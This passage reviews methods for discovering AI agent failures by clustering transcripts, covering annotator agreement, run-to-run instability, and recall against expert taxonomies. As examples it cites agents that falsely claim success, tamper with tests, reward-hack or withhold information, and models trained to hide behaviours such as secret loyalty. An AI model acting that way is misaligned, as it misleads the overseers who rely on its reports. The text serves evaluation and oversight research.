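Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, measured human agreement on real agent failures. Two panels of three annotators each read 182 failed runs from a large collection of benchmarks. For each of 18 failure types, they decided whether it applied to the run. Kappa between the panels was 0.66 when pooled over all the types. (The main text attributes the same figure to two annotators, 200 runs and 12 types, so its exact basis is unclear.)

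The pooled figure hides a wide range:

| Failure type | Runs flagged by panel 1 | Runs flagged by panel 2 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change made in the wrong place | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| False claim of success | 23 | 16 | 0.74 |
| Bug in the agent's algorithm | 25 | 26 | 0.66 |
| Wrong result from a calculation | 22 | 7 | 0.45 |
| Grader enforced an unstated requirement | 16 | 34 | 0.32 |
| Agent stopped too early | 0 | 3 | 0.00 |

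The perfect score comes from only two runs. The low score for unstated requirements is more informative, because annotators using that label have to decide whether the agent or the grader was at fault. The totals and the kappa imply that the panels agreed on only about 10 of these runs. Unstated requirements would have made up 9% of failures in a report based on the first panel and 19% in one based on the second.

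Shi and colleagues excluded the six failure types with a kappa below 0.5 from their main results. This makes the published counts more reliable, but it also favours failures that are easy to recognise. A failure type can have a low kappa because its definition is vague, or because the failure is subtle and important.

The researchers then tuned an LLM judge to apply the remaining 12 types. It reached a pooled kappa of 0.51 against a combined set of human labels, which counted a type as present if anyone on either panel had flagged it. Even that score is probably too high, because the researchers had revised the definitions over 14 rounds using the same 182 runs. The judge flagged unverified claims by the agent in one run, compared with 21 runs in the human labels.

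The kappas measure how consistently people applied the list of categories, but none of these figures shows whether a second clustering would produce the same list. The list came from a separate sample of failures. A Claude model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each failed run, and the team clustered the explanations and merged near-duplicates by hand. They report doing this once.

### When each analyst writes the codebook

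Armstrong and colleagues (1997) tested whether people produce the same categories from the same text. In *The Place of Interrater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, they asked six researchers to identify themes in one focus-group transcript. The researchers agreed closely on the basic themes, but each "packaged" them differently.

One transcript and six people are too few to show how much packaging varies in general, but the distinction between noticing events and packaging them is useful for agent failures. Six developers who read the billing run might all notice the failed repairs, the altered test and the false report of success. One might classify all three as dishonesty, another as poor debugging, and a third as the result of pressure from a test that would not pass. Their counts of dishonesty would then differ, and they would propose different changes to the model.

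Qualitative researchers disagree about whether such differences are a fault. O'Connor and Joffe (2020) argue in *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research* that measuring agreement can make an analysis more systematic and easier to communicate, though they acknowledge that some of their colleagues consider it inappropriate.

In *One size fits all?*, Braun and Clarke object to treating agreement as a universal standard. They accept it in what they call coding reliability research, where several people apply a fixed codebook and try to keep personal bias out. Their own method, reflexive thematic analysis, has no codebook and does not need a team. The researcher develops themes through long engagement with the material and treats their own perspective as a resource. Braun and Clarke call demanding agreement from such work "illogical, incoherent and ultimately meaningless". They also describe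 intermediate approaches, in which teams use a shared codebook to divide up the work but do not usually score their agreement.

Much of the dispute depends on whether a category records a fact or an interpretation. If two coders disagree about whether an agent changed the expected value in a test, one has misread the transcript or the definition is unclear. But two careful readers might disagree about whether the agent had stopped trying to understand the bug, and each might have a good case.

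O'Connor and Joffe have the stronger argument when a developer publishes a rate of tampering, because the rate is a factual claim and means little if another coder would have halved it. Braun and Clarke's objection is stronger when the aim is to propose categories. Six analysts who group the material differently will suggest more possible failure modes than six who have learned to agree, and a developer can test the suggestions afterwards.

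This defence doesn't extend to a pipeline whose categories change between runs only because the random seed changed. Braun and Clarke value differences that come from a researcher's considered perspective, which the researcher can explain and a reader can weigh.

### Where two runs part ways

A rerun of a pipeline like Clio can differ from the first run at several steps. The pipeline may draw a different sample of transcripts. The language model may word the summaries differently, which changes their embeddings. K-means may start from different centres, and the naming model may receive a different 50 members of a cluster.

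K-means can return very different clusters from the same data when only the starting centres change. With k = 3 and the seven points from earlier (1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 and 30), starting the centres at 1, 10 and 30 gives the clusters {1, 2, 3}, {10, 11, 12} and {30}, with a sum of squared distances of 4. Starting them at 1, 2 and 3 gives {1}, {2, 3} and {10, 11, 12, 30}, with a sum of 273.25. The algorithm stops at this worse result because no point is closer to another centre than to its own.

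Analysts usually deal with this by running k-means from many starting positions and keeping the result with the lowest sum. They can also fix the random seed so that the software makes the same random choices every time. This guarantees an identical rerun, but it doesn't make the result any less arbitrary.

Seeds don't fully control the language models either. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi, 2026) cites earlier research that found hosted models can give different outputs to the same request, even under settings that should make them deterministic.

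### Asking the same question ten times

Bagal and colleagues measured how much the categories themselves change when a language model repeats an analysis. They used private customer-support feedback in several languages, in sets of 100, 1,000 and 5,000 records. They asked each system for the top five reasons customers gave feedback, the top three problems customers had, and the most important feature requests. In the main experiments, on 100 and 1,000 records, they repeated each request ten times with the same records and instructions.

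Every answer was a ranked list of themes, each with a count, a short summary and up to five example records. Since the same theme might be worded differently in two runs, the researchers embedded the theme names and treated two names as a possible match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.82. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings align, and is 1 when they point in the same direction. Each theme could match at most one theme in the other run, so a broad theme could not match several narrow ones.

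The main measure was theme churn, the share of categories that find no counterpart when two runs are compared:

churn = 1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of themes in the two runs, and M is the number of matched pairs. If each run lists five themes and two pairs match, churn is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. The researchers averaged churn over all pairs of runs for each question, then over the three questions.

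Eight models first received the 100 records directly and grouped them in a single call. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, had the lowest churn at 0.616, meaning that on average more than 60% of its themes had no counterpart in another run. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest at 0.877.

A separate experiment used Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,000 records to compare three methods. The first gave the model all the records at once. The second split them into ten batches, had the model analyse each batch, and merged the results in a final call. The third used an agent with access to a stored taxonomy, in which an earlier process had defined themes and labelled every record.

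| Method | Theme churn | Disagreement over the counts of matched themes |
|---|---|---|
| All records in one call | 0.765 | 0.244 |
| Ten batches, then a merging call | 0.841 | 0.247 |
| Stored taxonomy | 0.104 | 0 |

The single-call and batch methods did this badly even with a prompt that instructed the model to be consistent by using standard labels, keeping the boundaries between themes stable and breaking ties by fixed rules. The count disagreement is the difference between two counts divided by the larger one, so 0.244 would mean, for example, that one run reported 100 complaints about billing and the next reported about 76.

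The stored taxonomy's advantage is real, but it comes from skipping the step that matters most for discovering failures, which is building the taxonomy. The agent chose which existing themes to report and looked up their counts, so the counts never changed. Bagal and colleagues never rebuilt the taxonomy, and they acknowledge that doing so could simply move the instability to that step. The result supports developers settling on one taxonomy before they track known failures from month to month, but it doesn't show that a second attempt at discovery would produce the same taxonomy.

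The churn figures are also uncertain. When the researchers repeated the 100-record test of Fable 5, making one call at a time, churn was 0.552 instead of 0.616. Churn was 0.623 with 1,000 records and 0.726 with 5,000, but the last figure comes from only three usable answers per question, and its 95% interval runs from 0.197 to 1. The evidence that churn grows with the size of the collection is therefore weak.

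The matching rule has an even larger effect. In the repeated 100-record test, lowering the similarity threshold from 0.82 to 0.76 cut Fable's churn from 0.552 to 0.357, while raising it to 0.90 increased churn to 0.812. The stored taxonomy was more stable than the raw model at every threshold, so that comparison is much more reliable than any single churn figure.

Two further differences limit what the study implies about failure discovery. The models grouped the records directly, without the separate embedding and clustering steps of a pipeline like Clio. Customers also usually state their complaints outright, while a reader has to infer the failure in the billing run from events many steps apart. That could make agent transcripts harder to categorise consistently, but the study did not test this.

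### Why another system looked stable

Lu and colleagues got a much more encouraging result with AutoTraceGT, their automated version of grounded theory, which codes agent runs in batches until new batches add few categories. They tested it on three collections of agent runs with four language models, and ran it three times for each of the 12 combinations, using different transcripts from the same collection each time. The average cosine similarity between codebooks from the same combination was 0.923.

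The average similarity between replicates was 0.923, but codebooks from different combinations had a median similarity of 0.791. They all describe agents' behaviour in similar language, so their embeddings point in roughly the same direction. If we treat 0.791 as the chance level and correct for it as kappa does, 0.923 is about 63% of the way from chance to identity. The highest score between two different combinations was 0.94, above the average for replicates.

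This baseline includes some comparisons between related codebooks. With 36 codebooks, 162 of the 594 comparisons between combinations involve the same collection of transcripts but different models. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues compared only codebooks from different collections and found an average similarity of 0.777.

In the same experiment, Lu and colleagues wrote three versions of the prompt for the first coding stage and ran each with the transcripts in two different orders. Codebooks from different prompts had an average similarity of 0.932, against 0.929 for the same prompt with a different order. Changing the wording therefore made no more difference than shuffling the transcripts. This is reassuring only about minor rewording, because all three prompts asked for the same kind of analysis.

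A similarity of 0.923 and a churn of 0.6 or 0.7 can both be right, because the two measures respond to different changes. Lu and colleagues describe their measure as comparing codebook centroids, which are average positions, so it can miss differences in how codebooks divide up their material. Churn compares categories one by one.

The two measures can give opposite results. Suppose one codebook has two categories with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has two at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The highest cosine similarity between categories from different codebooks is 0.8, just below the threshold Bagal and colleagues used, so no categories match and churn is 1. But the average positions, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.7), point in exactly the same direction, so the similarity between the codebooks is also 1. Armstrong's six researchers, who agreed about the content but organized it differently,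 would score roughly like this.

In one test, Lu and colleagues removed an instruction that encouraged the system to merge new categories into existing ones, then repeated the later stages of an analysis. The new codebook had 26 categories instead of 20, yet its similarity to the original was 0.957. At least six of the new categories must have lacked a one-to-one counterpart in the original, so churn was at least 0.13 and could have been much higher.

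The tasks also differed, because AutoTraceGT produced complete codebooks while Bagal and colleagues asked for short lists of the most important themes. If a model found the same ten themes on every run but ranked them at random, two top-five lists would share 2.5 themes on average, a churn of 0.5. Some of the instability in the customer-feedback study may therefore come from how the model ranked themes rather than which themes it found.

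Neither study establishes how often a particular failure mode would reappear. An average over a whole codebook is especially unsuited to this question because it barely changes when one category, such as test tampering, disappears. If a codebook has 20 categories with no vocabulary in common and loses one, the similarity between the old and new centroids is still about 0.97, so churn is only 0.03. Real categories share more vocabulary, so the drop would normally be even smaller.

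A developer would learn more by repeating the whole pipeline and counting how many runs find each category. If one run has a 30% chance of finding tampering, ten independent runs have only about a 3% chance of all missing it (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). An unstable pipeline can therefore still be useful for discovering failures if analysts pool the candidates from several runs and check each one. Analysts who run it once and treat the list as complete could miss failures that another run would find.

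### Stable and wrong

A more basic limit of repetition is that a method can make the same mistake every time. Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Repeatability is not recovery*, using text whose true categories they knew. They studied latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), an older method that treats each topic as a set of word probabilities and each document as a mixture of topics.

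The researchers invented five sets of ten topics, ranging from topics with separate vocabularies to topics whose vocabularies overlapped heavily. They used each set to generate 50 collections of 1,000 documents. They ran LDA 50 times on every collection and compared the topics from repeated runs with each other and with the topics that had generated the text.

In most conditions, the LDA runs resembled each other more than they resembled the true topics, even though the researchers compared them with the true topics only when they had given LDA the correct number of topics. The exception was the set with completely separate vocabularies, where each topic's ten most important words matched the true topics at least as closely as they matched between runs. The full word probabilities in that set were still closer between runs than to the true topics.

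Some gap is expected, because repeated runs on the same documents share whatever is unusual about those documents. But the same applies to a developer who reruns a pipeline on one sample of transcripts. If the sample contains few long agent runs, every repetition will have the same shortage.

Repeatability did give some indication of the right number of topics. On most of the measures, Magsarjav and colleagues found that agreement between repeated runs rose or levelled off near ten topics, the true number. This pattern was clearest when the topics were well separated and weakest when they overlapped heavily. Analysts often use stability in this way to choose the number of clusters.

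Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál explained why stability can mislead in a 2006 paper, *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*. They considered methods that, like an ideal version of k-means, always find a clustering that minimizes their objective function. With enough data, such a method is stable if only one clustering reaches the minimum, and unstable if symmetry in the data makes several tie. A stable clustering can therefore still have the wrong number of groups.

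If three groups of three points lie at 1–3, 11–13 and 21–23, and k is set to 2, merging the first two groups fits the points exactly as well as merging the last two. Different runs may then give different answers, and an analyst might correctly suspect that k is wrong. If the last group lies at 31–33 instead, merging the first two fits clearly better, and every run that finds the best solution will merge them. There are still three groups, so k is still wrong, but the analyst no longer sees the disagreement between runs that would suggest it.

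Data with no groups can produce clusters that are just as stable. For example, the best three-way split of the evenly spaced numbers from 1 to 12 is the same every time someone calculates it.

The same is true of the earlier example, in which k-means grouped agent runs by subject and scattered the false claims across clusters. An analyst who reran k-means a hundred times and kept the best solutions would find that they agreed perfectly and that none had a cluster about deception. Using several language models to write the summaries might help, but only if the models don't all miss the same things.

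Storing the categories makes an error even more repeatable. If cluster 212 were stored under the name "Rewrites tests to get a pass", every lookup would return the same 400 cases, even though 300 of them were legitimate repairs.

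## How clusters compare with human judgement and known answers

Rerunning a pipeline can't expose a mistake that every run makes, so researchers have to compare the clusters with something outside the pipeline. They have used generated conversations with known topics, hand-compiled lists of failures, and readers' judgements of whether a cluster's name fitted its members.

### Clio on conversations with known topics

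Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 conversations that Claude had written. They chose 20 broad topics, such as financial planning and theological questions. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful divided each into narrower topics. Claude then wrote opening messages on the narrower topics and continued each conversation as if answering a real user. The messages varied at random in length, tone and language, with 15 languages in equal shares.

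Clio summarised these conversations and grouped them into base clusters without any information about the topics. Tamkin and colleagues then gave Claude the 20 correct topics, which revealed much of the answer, and Claude placed each base cluster under the topic that fitted best. A conversation counted as correct if its cluster was placed under the topic Claude had written it for. Accuracy was 94%, compared with 5% for random guessing.

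This is good evidence that summarising, embedding and clustering preserve a conversation's subject, because a serious fault in any of these steps would have lowered the score. The result holds in many languages, with accuracy ranging from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. But the test doesn't measure discovery, since Clio didn't have to work out what the topics were.

Tamkin and colleagues also ran Clio on the same conversations without supplying the topics, which is much closer to how an analyst would use it. They inspected the results and found them sensible, but gave no accuracy figure. Clio did poorly on geopolitics, putting a large share of those conversations in a category called "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", where an analyst interested in political questions would not think to look.

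Even a perfect score would be little evidence that Clio can find rare misconduct. The 20 topics had about 974 conversations each. If 20 conversations had instead shown some unusual misbehaviour and Clio had misplaced all of them, its accuracy would have fallen by only 0.1 percentage points. The scoring also works on whole clusters, so a topic can be recovered only if it dominates at least one. With clusters of about 100 conversations, the size Tamkin and colleagues assume in their cost estimate, a common topic could fill nine or ten clusters, but the 20 unusual conversations couldn't make up the majority of even one, however similar their summaries were.

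The generated conversations were also probably easier to sort than real ones. Claude wrote each of them about a single narrow topic, and Claude models later summarised them and assigned their clusters, so the models that wrote and sorted them probably had similar ideas of what belongs in each cluster. Real conversations often move between topics. Reviewers checked Clio's summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the requests.

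Most importantly, the known answers were the topics of users' requests, not how the assistant behaved, so a pipeline could recover all 20 topics and still mix honest and dishonest runs within each one.

A second test used 19,488 conversations on 18 worrying topics, such as drug manufacturing and dangerous home medical procedures. Accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues put this down partly to overlapping topics (fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice, for instance) and partly to Claude's evasiveness about harmful content, which may also have made the generated conversations worse. The overlap is a flaw in the test, but evasiveness would also matter in practice, because a model that is evasive when it summarises harmful conversations would write vague summaries of real ones too. The topics in this test were also still common ones, defined by what the user wanted.

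### Failure lists made by people

A list of failures that experts compiled from real agent runs avoids some of these problems. Lu and colleagues compared AutoTraceGT, their automated version of grounded theory, with an expert taxonomy that Zhu and colleagues published in 2025. The taxonomy covers the benchmarks ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home), GAIA (questions for a general assistant) and WebShop (online shopping). The experts also wrote down why each run failed.

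AutoTraceGT used GPT-5-mini to build a codebook for each benchmark from the failed runs. GPT-5 then judged which of the codebook's categories described the same failure as one of the experts' categories. Recall is the share of the experts' failure modes that had a match in the codebook. GPT-5 also judged, for each run, whether any category in the codebook covered the expert's explanation.

| Benchmark | Expert failure modes | AutoTraceGT categories | Recall | Recall of one-pass baseline | Runs whose explanation was covered |
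|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 15 | 20 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 82.4% |
| GAIA | 11 | 17 | 73.7% | 54.5% | 58.0% |
| WebShop | 10 | 13 | 90.9% | 63.6% | 87.9% |

The last column is probably the most useful to a developer. On GAIA, the codebook covered nearly three quarters of the experts' failure modes, but for 42% of the runs it had no category for what the expert thought had gone wrong.

Some of these percentages are impossible given the counts beside them. With 15 failure modes, recall could be 73.3% (11 of 15) or 80.0% (12 of 15), but not 75.0%. WebShop's figures would make sense if the experts had listed 11 failure modes instead of 10, since 90.9% is 10 of 11 and the baseline's 63.6% is 7 of 11. GAIA's are harder to explain, because 73.7% fits 14 of 19 while the baseline's 54.5% fits 6 of 11. The shares of AutoTraceGT's categories that matched an expert category are also inconsistent.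 Lu and colleagues report 60.0%, 63.2% and 88.9%, but their counts of 7, 8 and 2 unmatched categories would give 65%, 53% and 85%. Neither the main text nor the appendix explains the differences. The nearest possible recall figures are within about two points of the published ones, so the broad finding that AutoTraceGT covered most of the experts' list probably holds. The decimals are not meaningful, and with lists this short, a single failure mode changes recall by 7 to 10 points.

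The one-pass baseline gave GPT-5-mini as many transcripts as would fit in one prompt and asked for a codebook. AutoTraceGT's recall was 15 to 27 points higher across the three benchmarks. Lu and colleagues credit its repeated rounds of coding, but its codebooks were also larger, with 20, 17 and 13 categories against the baseline's 10, 12 and 10. Each extra category is another chance to match the experts' list, so a fairer comparison would have asked the baseline for the same number of categories. It would also help to know how many of the experts' failure modes a model could guess without reading any transcripts, since failures like repeating a step or skipping a check are easy to predict.

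### Checking the judge and the leftovers

These recall figures depend on what the judge accepts as a match. The judge compares each expert failure mode with every category in the codebook, so even a low error rate per comparison can produce many false matches. If it wrongly matched unrelated descriptions 5% of the time, a failure mode compared with 20 categories would have a 64% chance of at least one false match (1 − 0.95²⁰).

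Lu and colleagues therefore had two graduate students label 100 pairs of categories, half of which the judge had matched. Cohen's kappa with the judge was 0.66 for one student and 0.76 for the other, about the same as between the two students (0.74). The first student rejected four of the judge's 50 matches and accepted 13 of the 50 pairs it hadn't matched, while the second rejected three and accepted nine. The judge was stricter than the students, so false matches probably didn't inflate recall by much.

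The students and the judge compared only definitions. The people and the pipeline could still apply equivalent definitions to different transcripts, so the check supports AutoTraceGT's ability to propose categories but does not show how well it assigns transcripts to them.

The 17 categories with no match on the experts' list deserve more attention than the matched ones because they are the closest this study comes to discoveries. In one GAIA category, the agent announces a new plan and then carries on as before. The experts had sorted failures by which part of the agent's reasoning went wrong, and this one falls between planning and acting. The same two students read excerpts from all 17 categories and judged each to be a real behaviour. They agreed that 14 were related to failure. Lu and colleagues say the other three accompany failure but are not failures themselves, but their counts imply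 that the students agreed on this for only one and were split on the other two.

The perfect score is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Finding no spurious categories among 17 is statistically compatible with a true spurious rate as high as 16%. The students also read the pipeline's notes alongside the excerpts, which may have made its interpretation more persuasive. Mixing in a few invented categories would have shown whether the students were willing to reject any.

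Recall against a human list should also be compared with the recall of a second human team. Armstrong's six researchers divided up the same focus group transcript differently, and a second team of experts might well recover only three quarters of the first team's failure modes. In that case AutoTraceGT's 75% would match human performance, but if a second team would recover nearly all of them, it would fall well short. Lu and colleagues' results don't show which is true.

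### LOGOS and the MAST taxonomy

*LOGOS* (Pi, Yang and Nguyen, 2025) reports an even higher score against MAST, a taxonomy of failures in systems where several AI agents work together. To produce MAST, six experts each spent more than 20 hours coding 200 records of such systems. In LOGOS, a language model writes short codes for each transcript, and the codes are then clustered with k-means. This produced 286 codes, which a language model condensed into 30 clusters. Another step matched these with MAST's categories. The best configuration matched 88.2% of them, and the average was 80.4%.

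The 88.2% is 15 of 17 categories, which appear to be MAST's 14 failure modes plus the three broad headings above them. Headings such as "inter-agent misalignment" are easy to match. Without them, the score would be 12 of 14, or 86%. LOGOS missed two failure modes: conversation reset, in which agents needlessly restart a discussion, and information withholding, in which an agent fails to pass on something its partners need. Missing the second is worrying because a system that hides information from the people or agents relying on it can do serious harm.

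Readers can check only ten of the 12 matches against named MAST failure modes. In place of the first two failure modes, the published list has "Opening & Greetings" and "Founder Introductions & Credentials", which come from a separate analysis of start-up pitch videos. Pi and colleagues say they confirmed the full set of matches by hand.

Their matching rule was also lenient. One LOGOS cluster could match any number of expert categories, and a cluster about resolving ambiguity counted towards three separate failure modes. Under the same rule, LOGOS got a perfect score on a collection of videos about programming with AI with only eight clusters, seven of which counted as matches for the expert category "Expertise". A cluster called "AI Behavior, Reliability, and Limitations" can match almost anything people say about programming with AI, so LOGOS's perfect score is weak evidence that its clusters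 agreed with the experts' categories.

Pi and colleagues decline to calculate precision, arguing that an exploratory method should not be penalized for finding things the experts left out. Eight of the 30 clusters, including ones on mishandled login credentials and overconfident wrong assertions, matched nothing in MAST. These clusters may be discoveries or mistakes by the pipeline, and the only way to find out is to read the transcripts, as Lu and colleagues had their students do.

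### Whether a name fits its cluster

Known answers are often unavailable, so researchers also ask whether people can make sense of the clusters. In 2009, Chang and colleagues introduced a test called word intrusion for topic models. These models describe each topic by its most probable words. A person sees several of those words mixed with one from another topic, and tries to find the intruder. In "invoice, payment, receipt, glacier, ledger", nearly everyone would pick "glacier". If people can't find the intruder, the topic's words probably have little in common.

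Because this takes people's time, researchers usually rely on automatic coherence scores instead. The most common, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), measures how much more often two words appear together than chance would predict:

NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

If two words each appear in 10% of documents and appear together in 5%, the score is ln(5) / −ln(0.05), or about 0.54. Words that occur independently score 0, and words that only appear together score 1. A topic's score is an average of the scores for pairs of its top words.

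Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2025), in *PROXANN*, object to both methods. Hoyle and other colleagues had already reported in 2021 that automatic scores exaggerate differences between topics compared with human judgement. Testing words is also wrong if an analyst will use the clusters to classify documents, because a topic's top words may go together perfectly even when the documents assigned to it don't.

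Their alternative imitates what an analyst does. A person reads seven documents and 15 keywords from a cluster and writes a name for it. The person then reads seven more documents, rates how well each fits the name from 1 to 5, and ranks them. The model's scores for these seven range from central to barely related. If the clustering is good, people's ratings should put the documents in roughly the same order as the model's scores. The researchers measure this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

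They tried this on Wikipedia articles and summaries of US congressional bills, using eight topics from each of three models and at least four recruits per topic. The recruits agreed fairly well about the Wikipedia articles (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.55 to 0.71 for the ratings) but poorly about the bills (0.31 to 0.37). When the researchers built clusters from Wikipedia's own categories, alpha rose to 0.80. People can therefore do the task consistently when a cluster has a clear subject. Much of the disagreement probably comes from muddled clusters, although the bills may also have been harder for recruits without legal training.

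The oldest method, LDA, matched people's judgements best on Wikipedia. BERTopic, which is the closest of the three to Clio because it clusters embeddings, did worst. For several of its topics, people's order tended to be the reverse of the model's. One of its clusters had keywords such as "yard", "season" and "league", and people's names for it ranged from "Sports champions" to "Professional Basketball and Baseball Players". The study shows that a modern embedding method can produce clusters that people find harder to use than those from a method more than 20 years old. It used only a few topics and BERTopic's default settings, so it doesn't show that embeddings are always worse.

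NPMI did not help tell good topics from bad, since its correlation with the human results was between −0.18 and 0.01. Language models given the same task as the recruits did better, and Hoyle and colleagues conclude that the best of them can stand in for a human annotator. That is a modest standard, because when the researchers ranked topics by how well the ratings matched the model, one person's ranking had a correlation of 0.41 with everyone else's on Wikipedia and only 0.09 on the bills. The best language models scored 0.48 and 0.34. A single stand-in also can't reproduce disagreement among several people, which Hoyle and colleagues regard as one of the clearest signs of a bad cluster.

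### A fitting name can still hide a failure

Clio does well on a simpler version of this check. Tamkin and colleagues' reviewers examined 5,904 conversations in 183 clusters and found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. Titles were accurate for 99% of clusters from ordinary traffic and 96% of clusters from conversations that safety systems had flagged. The inaccurate titles for flagged conversations were usually too vague about the type of harm.

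Reviewers check only whether a cluster's members fit its title, so Cluster 212 would get a perfect score because all 400 of its members involve editing a test. Reviewers wouldn't count its 100 cases of tampering as errors, or the 150 cases in other clusters.

Like silhouette scores, human tests of coherence may favour clusters that share a topic over clusters that share a failure. A reader would easily spot a travel booking in a cluster of invoices. But a cluster of runs in which the AI made false claims about files it hadn't opened would look much less coherent at first glance if the runs dealt with invoices, travel and laboratory results. The reader would have to study each run to see what they had in common.

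A cluster's name can also fit its contents well but describe something other than a failure by the agent. The pipeline in *OmicsBench* found 15 clusters of failed attempts at bioinformatics tasks, and the researchers discarded three of them. Two, with 221 and 158 attempts, contained cases where a tool was out of service. The third combined 137 largely unrelated attempts. Some ran out of time without giving an answer, and in others, all from one task, the agent took gene positions from the wrong version of a genome. The researchers say that none of the three clusters captured a failure by the agents, but using the wrong genome version sounds like a real mistake that the clustering hid.

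The 15 clusters held 54% of all failed attempts, and the 12 that the researchers kept held 42%, so more than a fifth of the clustered attempts were in rejected clusters. The two outage clusters were presumably real patterns with a common cause, and would have come back on every rerun. A fully automatic pipeline would have reported them as failure modes. The researchers caught them by reviewing every cluster, but they didn't compare the LLM judge's descriptions of individual attempts with human ones, so those descriptions could still contain errors.

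### From known failures to unknown ones

Every recall figure above measures how well clustering finds failures that people have already listed, but developers want it to find unlisted ones. Recall can differ greatly between the two groups, because people tend to list the failures that are easiest to notice. Suppose an agent has ten conspicuous failure modes, all on the experts' list, and ten subtle ones that the experts missed. A pipeline that finds nine of the conspicuous ones and one of the subtle ones has 90% recall against the list but 10% recall on the unlisted failures it was built to find. Another pipeline that finds nine of each would get the same score against the list.

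A pipeline's success on known failures is better evidence of how it will handle failures that people missed only because they read too little. A failure that occurs in one run in 1,000 has an 82% chance of being absent from 200 transcripts, the number MAST's experts coded by hand. A pipeline that processes 100,000 transcripts would encounter about 100 cases. If they resemble failures it already identifies, its record on known ones is a reasonable guide to whether it will describe them correctly, though it must still group them into a cluster that somebody notices. For failures that people read but did not recognise, success on known ones is little guide, especially since the summarising models learned largely from human writing.

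Low recall is more informative than high recall. If a pipeline can't find failures that experts found in the same transcripts, there is little reason to trust it to find harder ones. A developer could make the test tougher by using recently discovered failures. The pipeline would run on transcripts from before each discovery, with language models trained before anyone had written about it.

### Planting a failure to see if clustering finds it

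The most direct test would be to hide a rare misbehaviour in a large collection of transcripts and see whether a clustering pipeline brought it to an analyst's attention. As of late 2026, no published study appears to have done this, though several have used known or planted misbehaviour to test other methods.

*Hodoscope* (2026) comes closest to testing whether clustering can reveal unknown failures. It rediscovered known ways of cheating on coding tasks by comparing GPT-5's actions on ordinary tasks with its actions on impossible ones. But the cheating was not rare, because the impossible tasks could not be passed honestly, and the comparison directed the method towards the runs that contained the cheating.

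Other tests specify what the model should look for. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), a language model receives ready-made groups of agent runs and has to pick out the ones that exhibit reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a similar test, HackBench, in which a monitor must identify the exact commands involved in natural and artificial hacks in real research runs. A good result on either test shows that a model can recognise reward hacking when asked about it, but an analyst looking for unknown failures can't ask such a specific question.

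In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to have known blind spots, then tested methods that search image embeddings for meaningful groups of pictures on which a classifier does badly. Because they controlled the blind spots, they could show that success depended on how many there were and which visual features defined them. The same design would suit transcripts, except that such methods start from a record of which pictures the classifier got wrong, and a developer looking for unnoticed misconduct has no such record.

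In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit to it. An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%.

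One of the tools gave the investigator summaries of the 50 transcripts that an automated auditor had rated most concerning or bizarre. This resembles the last stage of a clustering pipeline, in which an analyst reads summaries and decides what deserves attention. Overall success fell slightly, to 30.9%, but the effect varied by behaviour. The investigator identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, but identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute the tool's limits to its conversations, which mostly involved opportunities for sabotage. They also found more generally that investigators sometimes had the evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. A clustering test with planted behaviours should therefore record both whether a cluster contained the behaviour and whether an analyst recognised it.

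Models like these could supply the transcripts for such a test. A developer could mix 100 conversations that show a planted behaviour into 100,000 ordinary ones, then give the collection to an analyst who doesn't know what the behaviour is. Repeating this with different behaviours, at rates from one in 100 to one in 10,000, would show how rare or subtle a failure can be before the pipeline misses it. Some collections should contain no planted behaviour, to show how often analysts report a failure that isn't there. Someone would still have to think of each behaviour before planting it, so the developer should include some that are hard to describe in a sentence or that emerge only over many steps.

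## What it means when no new categories appear

Developers can always process more transcripts, so they have to decide when to stop looking for new failure modes. Qualitative researchers usually stop at saturation, when more data yields no new categories. A developer could do the same by processing batches of transcripts until the list of failure modes stops growing. The list might then be complete, but it could also have stopped growing because the remaining failures are rare, because the model that reads the transcripts fails to detect them, or because the software assigns them to existing categories.

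### How twelve interviews became enough

When Glaser and Strauss introduced saturation in 1967, they applied it to one category at a time. Saunders, Sim and colleagues (2017) quote the original definition in *Saturation in qualitative research*. A category is saturated when new data no longer add to what the researcher knows about it, and only after the researcher has looked for groups that "stretch diversity of data as far as possible". An analyst with a category for test tampering would therefore look for it in other programming languages, other models and other kinds of task, and would stop when they learned nothing more from new cases.

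Later researchers loosened this definition. Some still ask whether each category is fully developed, but others ask only whether new codes (category labels) are appearing, whether they have enough examples of categories they chose beforehand, or whether interviewees have started to repeat each other. Saunders and colleagues point out that any claim of saturation is essentially a prediction about unseen data, based on the data already collected.

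In *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006) studied how soon saturation happens. They analysed 60 interviews with sex workers in Ghana and Nigeria, six at a time, and counted the new codes in each set.

| Interviews | Country | New codes | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Ghana | 80 | 80 |
| 7–12 | Ghana | 20 | 100 |
| 13–18 | Ghana | 5 | 105 |
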